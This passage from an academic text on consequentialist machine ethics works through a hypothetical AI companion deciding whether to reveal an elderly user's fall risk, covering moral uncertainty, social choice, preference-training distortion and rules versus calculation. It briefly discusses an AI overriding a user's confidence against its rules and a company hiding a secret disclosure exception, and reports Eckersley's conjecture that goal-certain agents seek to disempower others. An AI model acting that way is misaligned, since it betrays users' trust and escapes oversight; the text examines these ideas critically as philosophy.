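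In *How to build nice robots* (2025), Stenseke proposes that a moral theory should not require its followers to solve problems they lack the resources to solve. A consequentialist can reply that the best option is still best even if nobody can identify it. She then has to explain to designers how a machine should choose when it cannot calculate the consequences.

### When to wait and find out

Ruth's companion could ask her to take a balance test before it decides. If a test could reveal for certain whether she would have a serious fall, the companion would keep silent if she would not (a 60 per cent chance), for a total of 220, and persuade her if she would (a 40 per cent chance), for a total of 196. The expected total would be 210.4. Keeping silent without a test already gives an expected total of 200, so information about her risk can add at most 10.4 points.

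A real test makes mistakes. Suppose it gives a warning to 80 per cent of people who would have a serious fall and to 20 per cent of those who would not. After a warning, Ruth's risk is 73 per cent, so the companion should persuade her. Without one it is 14 per cent, so the companion should keep silent. The expected total with this test is 205.4, so the test is worth taking if the trouble, delay and loss of privacy together reduce the total by less than 5.4 points. If no result could raise her risk above 48 per cent, the test would be worthless for this decision.

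Waiting also keeps options open, since the companion can tell Daniel later but cannot make him forget what it has said. A broken hip is hard to undo as well, so waiting has the highest expected value only if the information is likely to arrive before the fall and could change the choice. Calculating consequences takes time too. Stenseke imagines a utilitarian robot, Benthamizer, that is still calculating while the town square burns and a simpler robot has begun the evacuation.

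The company would benefit most from learning what share of users the update would harm. The update raises total welfare only if that share is below about 1 in 601, so an estimate of 1 in 2,000 leaves some room for error, but not much. A trial with 10,000 users would produce about 5 serious illnesses if the estimate is right and about 33 if the true rate is 1 in 300, a difference that would be hard to miss. But the trial would cause these illnesses to gain information, so the company should first search the records it already holds, where it may find much of the answer without harming anyone.

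## When the theories disagree or give no answer

A trial or a balance test can supply missing facts. But even a companion that could predict exactly what would happen to Ruth, Daniel and Maria might have no answer. Its welfare figures might be vague, two options might be impossible to rank, or its designers might not know which moral theory is correct.

| Why there is no answer | Example from Ruth's case | What an agent can do |
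|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Nobody knows whether she will break her hip | Estimate probabilities, or wait and find out |
| Vague measurement | Nothing makes her welfare exactly 40 and not 41 | Check whether the ranking holds for every reasonable figure |
| Options that cannot be ranked | A private year may be neither better nor worse for her than a safe one, nor equally good | Pick one and stick to it |
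| Uncertainty between theories | Total welfare favours silence, and leximin favours telling | Weigh the theories against each other |

More evidence removes ignorance but not vagueness. Just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, no fact about Ruth's year makes 40 the only correct figure. Suppose that every figure from 37 to 43 describes her year under silence equally well. Silence then totals between 197 and 203, always more than the 196 for persuading, so a utilitarian can ignore the vagueness. If every figure from 35 to 45 is reasonable, the totals run from 195 to 205, and the ranking depends on which figure the utilitarian uses. She can still limit the possible loss by choosing silence, which would fall short by at most 1 point, while persuading could fall short by 9.

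### Options that nobody can rank

Suppose Ruth compares a private year, in which Daniel knows nothing, with a safe year of bathroom rails and daily phone calls. She knows everything relevant about both, and neither seems better for her. If they were equal, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But a private year with a box of chocolates may still not seem better to her than the safe year, although it is clearly better than the private year without chocolates. If so, the two original years were not equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

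A sceptic can reply that one year is better but Ruth cannot tell which, and that the chocolates are too small a bonus to overcome her doubt. This reply is plausible if the years differ in ways she cannot foresee, but less so if the only question is which of two familiar lives suits her.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argued that such options are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compared the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was plainly more creative than a talentless sculptor. Chang then imagined a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. One small difference in talent hardly seems enough to make a comparable pair of artists incomparable. She concluded that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, though neither is better and they are not equal.

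Critics point out that reasoning by small steps also seems to prove that one grain of sand is a heap. John Broome attributes cases where a trivial bonus does not decide between two options to vagueness in the word "better". Designers do not have to settle this, since they can test whether such a bonus would decide the choice. If it would, the options were tied, and if not, the designers need a rule for unranked options.

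The simplest rule permits any option that no other option beats. It works for a single choice but can go wrong over a series of choices. A program that has chosen the private year with chocolates may swap it for the safe year, and later swap the safe year for the private year without chocolates. The rule permits each swap, but after both, Ruth has lost her chocolates and gained nothing. The program should keep a record of the options it has turned down and refuse any swap that leaves her with something worse than an option she already had.

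Total welfare ranks every pair of options once each person has a figure, but parity can arise earlier, when someone judges how well Ruth's year goes. Whoever gave silence 40 and persuading 50 had already weighed her privacy against her safety. Baum and Slavkovik allow an option to have a list of scores instead, such as one for privacy and one for safety. A program that uses such lists can leave some pairs unranked, but its designers must then decide what it should do with those pairs.

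### Weighing theories by their credibility

Suppose Ruth's designers have 40% confidence in total welfare, 35% in prioritarianism with logarithms and 25% in leximin.

| Theory | Credence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0.40 | Silence | Persuading | Telling |
| Priority (logarithms) | 0.35 | Persuading | Silence | Telling |
| Leximin | 0.25 | Telling | Persuading | Silence |

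They could follow the theory they find most credible, which favours silence. This method is easy to apply, but it gives no weight to the theories that favour persuading, which together hold 60% of their credence. The result also depends on how they divide the theories. If they split total welfare into a hedonist version and a desire-based version, each with a credence of 0.20, logarithmic priority becomes the most credible theory and the method favours persuading, even though both versions of total welfare still favour silence.

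William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), want an agent to take account of every theory it finds credible. If theories supply only rankings, they recommend the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option gets a point for each option ranked below it. Here each theory gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third, multiplied by its credence:

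- Persuading: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.35
- Silence: 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.15
- Telling: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.50

Persuading wins because no theory ranks it last. It also beats each alternative separately: theories with a combined credence of 0.60 rank it above silence, and theories with a combined credence of 0.75 rank it above telling.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result of a Borda count. Suppose the companion could also keep silent but play a jingle whenever Daniel or Maria visits, which would irritate them enough to lower each one's welfare by half a point. Every theory ranks this just below plain silence. With four options, first place is worth 3 points, and silence now wins with 2.15 points to persuading's 1.95.

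### Comparing stakes across theories

A Borda count also ignores how much is at stake under each theory. If the stakes can be compared across theories, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the average strength of the case for it under the different theories, weighted by credence in each theory.

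Silence scores 4 points higher than persuading under total welfare, and persuading scores 0.04 higher than silence under logarithmic priority. If these units were treated as equal, the result would depend almost entirely on total welfare, but only because logarithms are small numbers. The designers could instead assume that one extra point for someone at a welfare level of 80 has the same value under both theories. The logarithm rises by about 1/80 there, so they multiply the logarithmic scores by 80, and persuading's lead becomes 3.2. When the leads are weighted by credence, silence is ahead by 1.6 to 1.1. If the designers match the values at a level of 40 instead, silence is ahead by 1.6 to 0.6.

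Leximin is much harder to include because it ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. One could treat it as the limit of ever stronger priority for the worse off. But on the same calibration, the advantage it assigns to telling then grows without limit and outweighs everything else, even if the designers' credence in leximin is only 1%. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

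Another approach rescales each theory's scores so that its best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. If Ruth's own welfare stands in for leximin's score, persuading gets 0.81, silence 0.65 and telling 0.25. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalise the variance of the theories' scores, which measures how widely the scores spread. Both methods give a theory on which hardly anything is at stake as much influence as one on which a great deal is. Rescaling people's welfare to a common range has the same fault.

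Each of the designers' options now has a method that favours it. Following the most credible theory favours silence, a Borda count favours persuading, and expected choiceworthiness with unlimited priority favours telling. The designers may well be uncertain which method is correct. The regress objection is that if they assign credences to the methods, they need a further method for combining those, and may be uncertain about that one too.

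Sometimes the higher levels agree. If the designers have 60% confidence in the Borda count, 30% in following the most credible theory and 10% in the method that favours telling, then both the most credible method and a Borda count among the methods select persuading. But nothing guarantees such agreement. A more general reply is that people can reason well without first proving that their way of reasoning is correct. For example, statisticians disagree about how to weigh evidence, but that is no reason for doctors to ignore it. This reply shows that acting under moral uncertainty can be reasonable, but not which method to use.

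### An argument against complete rankings

All these methods assume that the designers could, in principle, find a theory worth believing. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that for some decisions no complete ranking of outcomes is satisfactory, so a machine that makes high-stakes decisions should not have one. He relied on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about outcomes that contain different numbers of people. The simplest has four conditions:

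- **Quality:** some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition:** an outcome does not get worse if everyone in it gains and extra people with lives worth living are added.
- **Inequality aversion:** if some people are well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same level of welfare, even one only slightly above the lower level.
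- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better.

Suppose that a million people at a welfare level of 90 satisfy the quality condition. Raising them to 91 and adding a vast number of people at 1 makes things no worse. Moving everyone to 2 is then at least as good, if there are enough extra people, and moving everyone from 2 to 3 is better. The vast population at 3 must therefore be better than the million at 90, which contradicts the quality condition.

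Ruth's companion never faces this conflict, because the same people exist whatever it does. But Eckersley was also thinking of programs that help allocate medical resources, which trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility.

He proposed two alternatives to a complete ranking. A machine could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, but it would have to leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three together contradict the fourth. Or it could assign a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition, so the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. With n conditions in the cycle, the minimum is 1/n instead of 25%.

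An agent that cannot rank its options might do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option. Eckersley considered none of these ideal. If the agent can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it can follow a more precise rule, such as taking the likeliest option only if it leads by some margin and otherwise asking for supervision. In Ruth's case, silence has a 0.40 probability of being best and persuading has 0.35, so a companion that required a margin of 0.10 would ask.

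One could reply that one of the conditions is false. Utilitarians reject the quality condition, since enough lives barely worth living have more total welfare than a million excellent ones. Eckersley thought it irresponsible to build such a contested answer into a machine. That is a fair point about legitimacy, but leaving the question open is not neutral, because a machine that does nothing also affects which outcome comes about. Eckersley conceded that his rules would sometimes violate the conditions, at least by inaction.

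He also considered letting machines learn their goals from people, and giving rival theories votes in an imaginary parliament. Neither avoids the theorem if the end result is a complete ranking. His own probabilities also fail to avoid it if the agent uses them to maximise expected choiceworthiness, because it then ranks every option by a single number. Being uncertain is therefore not enough to avoid the theorem, and any protection has to come from the decision rule.

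Eckersley conjectured that powerful agents with open-ended goals they are certain about will almost always try to disempower others. He also conjectured that agents uncertain about their goals will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. He proved neither. The second conjecture is doubtful, because an uncertain agent might find power useful on every theory it takes seriously.

### Asking people instead

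Designers who distrust every theory might prefer a program that follows society's views. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, lists three possible reasons: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, designers may want to avoid doing ethics themselves, and a crowd may be wiser than any of its members.

Seth Baum argues in "Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence" that society has no single view for a program to discover. Designers have to choose whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). A program cannot make these choices for them, because even a vote on whose views count would require someone to decide first who can vote.

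Each choice can change what the program does. If a driverless car learns how fast to go from its passengers, people who breathe the polluted air have no say. An environmentalist who drives fast gets a fast car if the program observes her driving, and a more efficient one if it asks how people ought to drive. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future. Researchers found discount rates from −6%, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes later gains worth nothing, partly because they used different methods.

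Aggregation is difficult even if everyone's view is clear. Suppose three people rank Ruth's options as follows:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silence | Persuading | Telling |
| B | Persuading | Telling | Silence |
| C | Telling | Silence | Persuading |

By two votes to one, silence beats persuading, persuading beats telling, and telling beats silence. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

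Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and a rule has to turn every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. The rule cannot meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
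- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why the jingle could change the winner.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings. If welfare can be measured and compared between people, adding it up gives a complete ranking in which irrelevant options make no difference and nobody is a dictator. Eckersley therefore thought the theorem might not apply to AI systems. But a poll that records only which option people prefer leaves out how much each option affects their welfare, so the theorem applies again.

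The best-known attempt to collect moral judgements for machines is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors mostly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries.

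In Baum's terms, anyone who found the website and wanted to play had standing. The website measured their views by making them choose between outcomes that were certain, although a real car would have only probabilities. A worldwide average would also hide the differences between countries. A utilitarian might see the preference for the young as a rough way of counting years of life, but visitors also tended to spare people of higher social status, which is hard to justify by appeal to anyone's welfare. The survey is good evidence of what its visitors thought, but designers need a further argument for making cars act on those views.

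In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who train models on people's judgements already face the problems of social choice, the study of how to combine individual views into collective decisions. They argue that developers should therefore use the field's findings on whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. For example, a good rule for combining answers should not change its result when someone adds a near-copy of an option, and should not reward people for misreporting their views.

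Baum and Slavkovik reply that voting only moves the moral question to the choice of voting rule, since someone still has to decide which properties the rule should have. Some people's experience may give them a better claim to be heard, so counting every vote equally may not be neutral. Some matters may not be for the group to decide. If a woman thinks nudity is wrong and wants her phone to block nude images, a vote among all phone users could override her about her own phone. Amartya Sen proposed giving individuals the final say over some such matters, but he also proved that this can conflict with the rule that a unanimous preference should prevail.

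The two positions are closer than they appear, because Baum and Slavkovik do not reject voting, and Conitzer and colleagues do not claim that any voting rule is free of values. A company that polls the public about secrecy at least has a procedure it can explain to Ruth. A consequentialist still judges the procedure by its effects. If a majority votes for a policy that makes people worse off overall, the policy's popularity counts in its favor only to the extent that people fare better under rules they have chosen.

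### What training on preferences computes

When developers train a language model on raters' choices between replies, they don't hold an explicit vote. They usually fit a reward model, a program that gives each reply a single score, to those choices and then train the language model to write replies that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every reply, this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, because the reward model ranks replies by how often raters prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 40% of raters rank Ruth's options as total welfare does, 35% as logarithmic priority does and 25% as leximin does. Raters then prefer persuading to silence 60% of the time and to telling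 75% of the time, an average of 67.5%, while silence averages 57.5% and telling 25%. These averages are half the Borda scores of 1.35, 1.15 and 0.50.

Some developers first replace the raters' votes on each pair of replies with the majority verdict. Training then ranks replies by how many pairs they win, which is another voting rule, Copeland's. Persuading also wins under that rule, but the two rules can give different results, and few users could find out which one shaped the model they are talking to.

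The problem with the jingle also affects reward models. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so many of the replies that raters compare are near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others. It works only if developers can say which replies are similar enough to count as copies.

Real reward models cannot score each reply separately. They score replies by shared features, so raising one reply's score changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can violate even unanimity. The model can rank one reply above another when every rater prefers the second, because that ranking fits the rest of the data better. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

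### How far training falls short of maximum welfare

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that models should be trained to maximise users' average utility because widely accepted axioms support adding utilities. Even if that is the right target, comparisons between replies may not contain enough information to reach it. If 60 people slightly prefer one reply and 40 strongly prefer another, the first reply wins most comparisons, though the second may do more good.

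Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the loss can be. They assume that each user's utility for a reply lies between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers reply x to reply y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where u is her utility and β measures how reliably her choices follow it. At β = 5, she would choose a perfect reply over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and a reply that is better by 0.1 about 62% of the time.

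Suppose 20% of users value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value the special reply at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special reply has an average utility of 0.20, and the others 0.08. But at β = 5, the special reply wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the 20% choose it nearly every time and the other 80% still choose it fairly often. Comparisons between any two of the other replies are also evenly split. If each user makes only one comparison, no training method can identify the special reply.

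Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. They prove that with one comparison per user and many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 5. The bound rises with β because more reliable choices show which reply a user prefers but reveal less about how strongly she prefers it.

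Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a weaker guarantee. If the model may change freely, its distortion is at most the square of that bound, or about 6.4 at β = 5. But developers normally keep a model close to its original behaviour, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose raters mostly compare replies a and b with a popular reply c, and seldom compare a with b. A few enthusiasts for b can give it a higher score than a, although a is better for people on average. If the original model almost never produces c, training mainly shifts it from a towards b, the worse reply.

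Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee in both settings. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat on average in comparisons, so it need not give each reply a single score. Gölz and colleagues' results are worst cases for imagined populations, so they do not show how much welfare any existing model loses.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces a related loss of welfare to how much weight each source of training data gets. Ordinary preference training settles where the effects of small changes in these weights on total welfare average to zero. Total welfare is at its maximum only if each effect is zero, so a developer who could still raise it by giving one group's data more weight has not reached the maximum.

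Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, trained on those comparisons and checked the results against ratings they had held back. They looked at six overlapping groups, including all participants and groups defined by features such as age and coffee expertise. Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mixture, had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group did worst, meaning that the best single mixture for that group would have given it 28% more welfare. Serving the four coffees equally often, without any training, reduced the figure to 1.12. Their own method, which adjusts the mixture to the groups a person belongs to, reduced it to 1.08.

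In a second study, a language model playing different characters rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The distortion for the worst-off group was 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.07 with the researchers' own method. Both studies use ratings as utilities, which assumes that a point on one person's scale equals a point on another's.

Developers could also collect more information from each rater. If each rater makes one comparison, an even split might mean that nobody cares or that each option has strong support from half the raters. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell these cases apart, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. Developers could then train for a prioritarian goal as well as a utilitarian one. How long a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strong her preference is.

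A developer who is unsure which goal is right has a reason not to build one in too early. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model trained on one weighting of objectives becomes less useful when people later judge it by another. The alternative is to keep a varied set of replies and choose between them at the end. Ruth's designers could then change their credences in the three theories without training a new model, but they would have to generate replies they never use.

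Better questions and personalised replies still serve only the people whose preferences the developer collects. That is harmless with coffee, because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. But a companion that learns to give Ruth the answers that people like her prefer will probably learn to keep her secret, and Daniel and Maria will not have rated any of its replies.

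## From judgement to action: calculation, rules and deference to people

Before developers trained models on people's preferences, a few researchers designed programs that estimate how much welfare each option would produce and choose the option with the highest total.

### Two machines designed to calculate

In 2004, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described Jeremy, an advice program named after Jeremy Bentham. The user lists the possible actions and estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each would bring to each person. CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, gives the sum as

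total net pleasure = Σ intensity × duration × probability

with one term for each person the action affects and displeasure counted as negative.

Suppose Maria asks Jeremy whether to drive Ruth to choir practice or leave her at home with a choir on the radio. She estimates intensity on a scale from −10 to 10 and duration in hours:

- Choir practice: Ruth 6 × 2 × 0.9 = 10.8, Maria −2 × 3 × 1 = −6, total 4.8
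- Radio: Ruth 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, Maria 0, total 4

Jeremy recommends choir practice. If the trip took Maria half an hour longer, her term would be −7 and the radio would score higher, 4 to 3.8. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that a machine can do such sums more reliably and impartially than a person. This is true of the addition, but Maria has to supply every estimate herself, and she is likely to make mistakes in those.

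Bentham's list of factors was longer. According to notes from Lander University, it included propinquity (how soon the pleasure comes), fecundity (whether it leads to more pleasure) and purity (whether it avoids leading to pain). Choir practice scores well on fecundity if Ruth meets old friends there. Maria could enter those later pleasures separately, but only if she thought of them.

The Andersons later turned to a theory with several duties, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it. Such a theory needs a principle for deciding which duty prevails, and they looked for one by generalising from judgements about particular cases, as they explain in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* in Philosophy Now. Their program for medical dilemmas dealt with three duties and 18 possible cases. It needed only four training sets to find a principle that covered the rest.

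Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, proposed a home robot that would calculate for itself which action was best. A Bayesian network would estimate the user's health from a wearable monitor and a medical questionnaire. A second network would map the dangers in the house, such as the chance of a fall on a wet kitchen floor. A decision network would combine the two with the robot's possible actions and a score for each result. A planner would then compute the best action for every situation the robot might face, taking later steps into account.

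The scores run from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. Suppose Ruth has a 10% chance of crossing the kitchen while the floor is wet and, if she does, a 5% chance of a fall, which scores −600. Mopping now then has an expected score of −3. Since a clean floor does almost nothing for her vital signs, a robot that counted only health would hardly ever mop. Cloos's planner avoids this by giving the robot a fixed reward for reaching its goal. Whoever sets that reward above 3 is accepting this risk to Ruth in exchange for a clean floor.

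Cloos proposed the Utilibot but did not claim to have built it. He planned to start with one user in a laboratory fitted with sensors, and to measure her welfare by her physical health and safety. A second version would add pleasure and pain, and a third would consider another person. In Ruth's case, the first version would ignore Daniel and Maria, and would count Ruth's anger at losing her secret only if it affected her physical health, for example by raising her blood pressure. It would therefore very probably phone Daniel.

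### What makes an act right and how to choose it

Cloos considered the objection that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an action for everyone. He replied that it confuses a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right, with a decision procedure, which is the method an agent should use to choose. For example, a hospital may judge its nurses by how well their patients recover and still want them to follow a checklist.

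He makes little use of this distinction in his own robot, because it still tries to maximise expected welfare. A consequentialist could go much further. She judges companions by their results, so if one that never calculates does more good than one that constantly calculates, she should prefer the first.

Act consequentialism applies the criterion to single acts: an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. With the original figures and an unweighted sum, the companion should keep Ruth's secret, because silence totals 200 and telling totals 185. The verdict would change if each of Ruth's points were worth four of anyone else's. Telling would then have the highest total, and the companion ought to phone Daniel.

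On a common version of rule consequentialism, an act is right if it is permitted by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. A good rule for companions might be to repeat a confidence only to get help when someone's life is in immediate danger, and to explain this to users at the start. Ruth's risk of breaking a hip is spread over a year, so under this rule the companion may urge her to tell Daniel but may not tell him itself. If she is lying on the bathroom floor and can't get up, it calls an ambulance.

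R. M. Hare combined rules and calculation in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles without calculating. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare placed real people somewhere between an imagined archangel, who has unlimited knowledge and no bias and could reason critically all the time, and a "prole", who could never do so.

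The obvious arrangement for a companion is that its designers do the critical thinking in advance and it follows the resulting rules in Ruth's house. Hare's archangel is never short of facts, whereas Ruth's companion knows Daniel mostly through his mother's stories about him. Speed and unselfishness alone therefore don't make the companion enough like an archangel to do its own critical thinking.

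Hare and a rule consequentialist can recommend the same program and still disagree about a single act. Suppose a faulty companion phones Daniel against its rules, and everyone ends up better off. Hare would say that the act was right, although the designers were also right to forbid it, while a rule consequentialist would say that the act was wrong.

### What happens to trust

Suppose 10,000 users each confide a secret like Ruth's over a year. Confiding is worth 5 points to each of them, because they feel relieved and get good advice. Telling a relative would raise total welfare by a further 20 points in each of 1,000 cases and lower it by 15 in each of the other 9,000.

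A companion that never tells produces 50,000 points. One that tells in exactly the right 1,000 cases would produce 70,000 if people went on confiding, but some will stop once they learn that it tells. If more than two in seven stop, the companion that never tells does more good.

The companion will also misjudge some cases. If it judges 90% of each kind correctly, it tells in 900 cases where it should and 900 where it shouldn't, and the net gain drops from 20,000 points to 4,500. Telling then produces no net gain if a little over 8% of users stop confiding. If the companion's accuracy is below about 87%, telling does more harm than good even if nobody stops confiding.

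One copy of the program could easily miss all this, because a single leak in one family may never become public and so seems to have a negligible effect on other people's trust. But users lose trust because they learn how companions in general behave. The company chooses for every copy at once, as with the evening question about medicine, so it should compare programs rather than single disclosures. An act consequentialist can agree, because releasing a program is itself an act. Act and rule consequentialism therefore differ less over what to put in software than over how a person should behave.

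The difference is clearest when a company considers deceiving its users. It could promise complete secrecy but build in a hidden exception for cases where telling someone does more good. Henry Sidgwick accepted that it may sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Sen and Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the colonial rulers who might run such an arrangement. An act consequentialist has no objection in principle, but she should expect the exception to become public, since hundreds of relatives would receive the phone calls. A rule consequentialist can object more directly if she requires rules the public could know about and accept.

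### Errors, manipulation and predictability

A planner can only be as good as the medical facts it starts from, as Cloos's robot illustrates. He wanted it to give a chewable aspirin to someone having a stroke, and described this as one of several "non-threatening actions". Doctors now advise against giving aspirin before a brain scan, because bleeding causes some strokes and aspirin can make them worse, but the planner would have given it anyway.

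Suppose 1,000 carers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly believing the aspirin will help, so about 50 of them will be wrong. If one program replaces them all, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 copies are wrong, and otherwise none are. The expected number of mistakes is 50 in both cases, so shared errors are not automatically worse for a utilitarian. They become worse if 1,000 simultaneous emergencies overwhelm the ambulances, or if nobody notices the mistake because there are no better carers to compare with. A rule such as "call an ambulance and give no drugs" limits how much damage a false belief can do.

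Manipulation is a further reason for rules. If a companion reveals a secret whenever it calculates that telling is better, anyone who can influence the calculation can get the secret. Daniel could claim that he is ill with worry, and a thief could claim to be Ruth's doctor. Somebody could still fake an emergency to deceive a companion whose rule has a narrow exception, but fewer lies would work and the company would know which ones to check.

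Della Foresta argues that consequentialism makes machines predictable, because it always selects an action, whereas a list of duties may select none when two duties conflict. But he assumes an observer with all the machine's information. Ruth doesn't know the companion's estimate of Daniel's distress, so she can't tell in advance whether her secret is safe. She can understand a rule about immediate danger and use it to decide what to confide.

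### Asking first

A companion can also ask somebody. Suppose it is 60% confident that a plan would raise Ruth's welfare by 10 points, and thinks the plan would otherwise lower it by 10. Acting at once has an expected gain of 2 points. If it first asks someone who can tell a good plan from a bad one 90% of the time, the expected gain is 5, because that person will stop most of the bad plans. Asking is worthwhile unless the delay would lower her welfare by more than 3 points.

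The companion is 60% confident, so with these stakes asking is better whenever the adviser is right more than 60% of the time. If the companion were 95% confident, the adviser would have to be right more than 95% of the time. An overconfident companion will therefore ask too rarely, and it can't discover this by calculating, because the calculation relies on the same mistaken confidence. So designers may do better to require it to ask before certain kinds of action, whatever it calculates.

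The companion can't ask Daniel without giving the secret away, so Ruth is the natural person to ask. She knows a great deal about her own life, and she may do better in the long run if she keeps making her own decisions, including some poor ones. John Stuart Mill defended individual liberty partly on these grounds, and a welfarist can accept them without treating autonomy as valuable in itself.

These arguments are weaker when the harm falls on other people. In the original figures, Ruth's wish for silence happens to suit Daniel and Maria. If her secret were that she had started driving again despite failing eyesight, strangers would be at risk, and her preference would do much less to settle what her companion should do. The arguments are also weaker for Edith, whose dementia prevents her from weighing the options, so her companion might have to rely on instructions she gave earlier.

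### Objections to fixed rules

J. J. C. Smart, an act utilitarian, called it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. If the point of the rule is to help people, he could see no reason to obey it when it hurts them. Suppose Ruth has secretly stopped taking her heart tablets but has promised her artificial companion that she will start again tomorrow. Her doctor assumes the tablets aren't working, prescribes a much stronger dose, and asks the companion whether Ruth has been taking them. The companion's rule is to keep her secrets unless her life is in immediate danger. If it keeps quiet because a single dose doesn't quite meet that test, it is following the rule even though doing so puts her at risk.

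The natural response is to add an exception for doctors who are about to prescribe, but other cases will call for other exceptions. The ideal rule would be to keep secrets except when telling does more good, which is no different from having no rule. David Lyons argued more generally in 1965 that some forms of rule utilitarianism require the same acts as act utilitarianism.

Rule consequentialists usually reply that they are choosing rules for people to accept, and people can't learn an endless list of exceptions or apply them honestly. That reply is less convincing for software, which can store ten thousand exceptions and has no selfish reason to misuse them. But Ruth still has to understand what she can safely confide, and every exception is another judgement that the companion may get wrong. The best rules for a machine may therefore be more detailed than the best rules for a nurse, but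 they must still be simple enough for users to understand.

Rules and deference can also do harm through inaction. In Della Foresta's example, a human driver is about to hit a self-driving car carrying five people. A second self-driving car, carrying one person, can leave the road to make room for the first to escape. Stopping to ask for help would lead to more injuries, and so would a rule that each car always protects its own passenger. He concludes that all the cars should share an impartial consequentialist ethic.

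A car with two seconds to act can't consult anyone, but Ruth's companion has weeks to do so. Designers could also write the cars' behaviour as a rule, since "make room for a car with more people in it" needs very little calculation. Either way, the scheme relies on honest passenger counts, because a driver who altered his car to report five passengers could force other people off the road. Della Foresta allows machines to use rules of thumb, so his view is closer to Hare's than his criticism of rules suggests.

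A consequentialist has to count the harm that a rule permits. In the example with 10,000 secrets, a companion that never reveals one gives up 20,000 points that a perfect judge could have gained. The consequentialist can accept that loss only because the available companions are far from perfect judges. If their accuracy improved and users came to trust their judgement, she should allow more exceptions.

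### Williams and the chemist

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do more damage. In a second case, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but will release nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Utilitarianism seems to require George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thought this was wrong for George and probably right for Jim, but in both cases he objected to how utilitarians reach the answer.

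Williams objected that utilitarianism treats George's deepest commitments as one more item in the sum, to be given up whenever other people's actions change the total. He called this an attack on George's integrity. His connected objection was that utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself.

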